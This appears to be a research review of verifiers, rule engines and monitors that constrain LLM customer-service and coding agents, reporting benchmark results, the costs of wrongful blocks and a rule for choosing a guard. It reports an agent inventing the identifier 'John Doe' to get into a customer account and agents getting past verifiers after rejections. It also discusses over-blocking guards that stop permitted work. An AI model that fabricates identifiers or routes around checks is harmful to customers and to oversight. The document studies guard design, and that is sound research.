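Sah and colleagues tested two open models, GLM-4-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, in three agent designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task three times with each combination of model and design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

In the simplest design, the model calls tools directly. In the second, called Triad, the same model also acts as a planner, which chooses the next step, and as a verifier, which approves or rejects each proposed action. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the domain's rules to the verifier's prompt. In both Triad designs, the agent gets up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects the third attempt, the software executes it anyway to keep the conversation going, so neither design can enforce a hard constraint.

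Each cell in the table gives the results for direct tool calls, Triad and Triad-Safety, in that order.

| Model and domain | Success | Safe success | Thousands of tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, airline | 22.7% / 25.3% / 23.3% | 0% / 0.7% / 0% | 32.5 / 86.3 / 90.1 |
| 20B, retail | 21.2% / 20.0% / 21.5% | 0% / 0% / 0.6% | 32.1 / 82.0 / 83.3 |
| 9B, airline | 28.7% / 26.0% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 5.3% / 4.7% | 58.3 / 130.2 / 128.7 |
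| 9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 4.4% / 2.9% | 52.9 / 114.3 / 107.7 |

The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct tool calls and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Tokens increased more than calls because the input to each new call also includes the planner's and verifier's earlier messages. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

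For the larger model on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the calls that broke a rule. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in every setting but one. Sah and colleagues report that the share of runs that still succeeded after an intervention ranged from about 21% for the larger model on airline tasks to almost zero on retail tasks.

### Whether the checks lowered safe success

Dantas and colleagues summarise this result as a claim that enforcement reduces safe success. They rate the evidence "very low", the lowest of four grades, because it comes from a single study of one kind of task and the main figures have no confidence intervals. This grade means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

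In the table, adding a verifier never lowered the rate of safe success, which was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. The largest change was an increase from one safe success in 150 runs to eight. These verifiers therefore did little to raise safe success in this experiment.

One likely reason is that the verifier was not set up to stop the most common violation. In 93.7% of retail runs with the larger model, the agent used an identifier it had made up. In one of them, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier's instructions require it to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, so it would probably have allowed this search.

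Dantas and colleagues explain the invented identifiers as a way around blocked actions, but the John Doe run had no verifier. Runs without a verifier made up a third of this model's retail runs, so at least 81% of them must have contained an invented identifier for the overall share to reach 93.7%. The 94.1% interception rate is also hard to reconcile with so many violations getting through, so it probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers.

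The low recovery rates also need a baseline for comparison. Among all runs with a verifier, those with neither rejections nor tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 18.7% for runs with rejections but no tool errors. Runs with both succeeded 7.7% of the time. The larger model's near-zero recovery rate on retail tasks is based on only three safety rejections, whereas on airline tasks the agent recovered from 32% of 25 such rejections.

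Executing the third rejected proposal had little effect on the results. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached a third rejection, and one of them succeeded. After rejecting a proposal, the verifier rejected the agent's next one less than 5% of the time. Most agents therefore got past the verifier and failed for other reasons.

Sah and colleagues added the planner and the verifier together and never tested the verifier alone, so the extra tokens can't all be attributed to checking. Adding the rules to the verifier's prompt changed token use by only −6% to +4%. A guard written in ordinary code would use no tokens for its checks, but the agent would still have to propose another action after each refusal.

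### Tests with newer models

Dantas and colleagues found no replication of the exact figures. They cite two benchmarks with a similar gap between acting safely and finishing the task, but in one of them an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably. Several 2026 studies use τ²-bench, and most of their results on airline tasks show that blocking helps agents finish.

Reddy and colleagues found that in the airline domain, the tools carry out many forbidden changes without an error message, so the agent doesn't notice that the final state is wrong. These unnoticed errors accounted for 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures. Four checks written in ordinary code raised that model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 61.2% to 71.6%. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the difference could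 be due to chance. In the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, extra checks brought no improvement.

Yu and colleagues' compiled rules raised the rate of safe success on airline tasks from 32.4% to 47.6% for a model with 26 billion parameters, and from 18.4% to 46.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. On retail tasks, the rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8% when every change needed a separate yes from the customer. When one yes could cover several changes, the increase was only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

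Some of the airline gain probably comes from making fewer changes. With the rules in place, Llama made only 28 changes to the database in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 succeeded without changing anything. The correct outcome in those tasks is to leave the booking alone, so an assistant that refused every change would also pass them. An airline whose customers mostly make permitted requests would probably see a smaller gain.

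Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found a small loss instead. Their rule-based guard, *LEANGUARD*, checks every call against formal rules. They proved that it applies these rules correctly, but not that the rules match the written policy. Five Qwen models succeeded on 72.7% of tasks without the guard. With it, they succeeded on 68.9% when told only that a blocked call had not run, and on 70.9% when also told which rule the call broke and given a hint. The 70.9% rate is not clearly different from the rate without the guard.

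### Refusals that include a way forward

Explaining refusals also reduced the number of blocked calls in Sankar and colleagues' tests, from 983 to 719, partly because agents were less likely to repeat the same mistake. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many refused actions should never happen, and agents are right to drop those, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean poor performance.

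A guard can also look for a permitted version of the blocked call. Sankar and colleagues' software tries small changes to the arguments and returns one only if it can prove that the rules allow it. They tested this on recorded refusals, 252 of which were due to the values in the call. The software found a permitted change for 88 of them, with a median time of 2 ms. In 64 cases, it directed a refund to the original payment method.

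The method covers only those 88 cases, about 5% of the 1,613 policy refusals. Most of the others needed something that changing the arguments cannot supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval. The agents never received the suggested changes, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the suggested call on its own, and it succeeded in 16 of them, compared with seven of the other 66. But those agents may simply have been better at the task. A changed refund would also need the customer's agreement again, because the guard accepts a confirmation only for the exact call the customer saw.

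Agent-C avoids some of these refusals by having the model replace a forbidden call before it runs. Soteria offers more guidance, because the agent already has a verified plan when the monitor blocks a call. The software shows the agent which steps remain and removes branches that no longer apply. He and colleagues compared it with an unguarded agent and with AgentSpec on 50 airline tasks:

| Model | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, AgentSpec | Safe success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard / Soteria |
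|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | $0.03 / $0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | $0.02 / $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 26% | 70% | $0.08 / $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 / $0.80 |

Soteria costs more per task because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. Dividing cost by the safe success rate gives a fairer comparison. With Opus, a safe success costs about $0.90 using Soteria and $0.61 without a guard. With Haiku, Soteria lowers the cost from $0.25 to $0.19 despite the extra planning.

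It is less clear how much the plan helps agents recover. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time, and the largest gain came when they switched on the monitor last. Gemini's safe success then rose from 38% to 62%, while its overall success stayed at 62%. They did not test the same monitor without a plan. Soteria had no violations in any test, but He and colleagues measured violations against the rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results.

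On another benchmark, which involves long tasks with files and documents, Opus's overall success rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6% with Soteria, but its rate of success without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%. Someone who saw only the overall success rate would conclude that the guard made the agent worse.

### Tasks that the rules make impossible

Restrictions can leave an agent with no permitted way to complete a task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 89 tasks under restrictions that companies commonly use. The strictest setting limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents discovered these limits only through ordinary error messages.

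Under restrictions, every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost per task rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%, and its cost per solved task went from about $0.63 to $1.85. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task rose from $0.21 to $0.32, although its success rate fell by 18 points. An operator who chooses a model based on tests without restrictions may therefore choose the wrong one.

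The restrictions made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. These tasks can account for at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss, so Sonnet 5 must have lost at least 10 points on tasks that were still possible. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. Few agents stopped early, which would have saved money on the impossible tasks.

Withholding permissions can have a much larger effect. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. Attacks that directly gave the agent harmful instructions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75% because those tasks rarely require changes.

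### How wrongful blocks add up

If a check wrongly blocks a share *f* of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, the chance that a run of *n* acceptable actions has no wrongful block is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

With a false positive rate of 1%, an agent has a 61% chance of getting through 50 checks without a wrongful block. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 95% over 50 checks and 61% over 500. An agent that goes through ten times as many checks therefore needs a false positive rate about a tenth as high to have the same chance of an uninterrupted run.

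A wrongful block doesn't have to end the task. If the agent recovers from a share *r* of such blocks, the chance that none of them ruins the run is

(1 − *f*(1 − *r*))^*n*

With *f* = 1% and *r* = 90%, this again gives 95% over 50 checks. Teaching an agent to recover from nine in ten wrongful blocks therefore helps completion as much as cutting the false positive rate tenfold, although the agent still spends time on each recovery. If a guard ends the run at every alarm, *r* is zero, which helps explain why so few tasks were finished at ProbGuard's strictest threshold.

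In practice, wrongful blocks tend to cluster because a faulty rule produces the same result every time. Yu and colleagues examined 15 refusals caused by their rule on basic economy bookings, and 14 came from a single task. A fault like this can make a few tasks impossible without affecting the rest. The formula would then overestimate the number of affected runs and underestimate the damage to each, since retrying does not help.

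A single average can also hide a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution. Their cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but their baggage check blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. Success rose by three points when they removed the baggage check.

Wrongful blocks can reduce task completion even when they add no measurable protection. In one of Ray's tests, a small judge model that blocked heavily reduced success on a set of office tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. No attack succeeded in this test with or without the judge.

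### Choosing a check

Dantas and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between designs. It uses three measurements: the safe success rate *SSR*, the added time *L*, and the coverage *C*, which is the share of the operator's rules that the design can express. The operator sets a time budget and a minimum coverage, then solves

maximise *SSR* subject to *L* ≤ *L*_budget and *C* ≥ *C*_min

Suppose an airline is considering four designs for its booking assistant, with these invented figures:

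| Design | Rules covered | Safe success | Added time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 80% | 58% | 30 s |
| Rule engine, with a judge for changes | 95% | 55% | 36 s |
| Judge for every call | 95% | 52% | 54 s |
| Rule engine with a verified plan | 95% | 65% | 90 s |

If the airline can accept a delay of at most 60 s and needs at least 90% coverage, it should choose the rule engine with a judge for changes. If it can accept a delay of 90 s, the verified plan is better. It should never choose the design that uses the judge on every call, because another design has the same coverage, higher safe success and less delay.

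The minimum coverage matters because a design can look safer by checking fewer rules. If the airline counts only violations of the rules that a design covers, the rule engine's 58% doesn't reflect violations of the fifth of the rulebook it leaves out, and a design that covered no rules would have every success counted as safe.

Dantas and colleagues could not apply their rule to published systems, because no study in their survey reports all three measurements consistently on the same tasks. The rule also doesn't count harm in failed runs. A design with 60% safe success and violations in the other 40% of runs would rank above one with 55% safe success and no violations. For hard constraints, the operator should therefore also limit the share of all runs, successful or not, that contain a violation.
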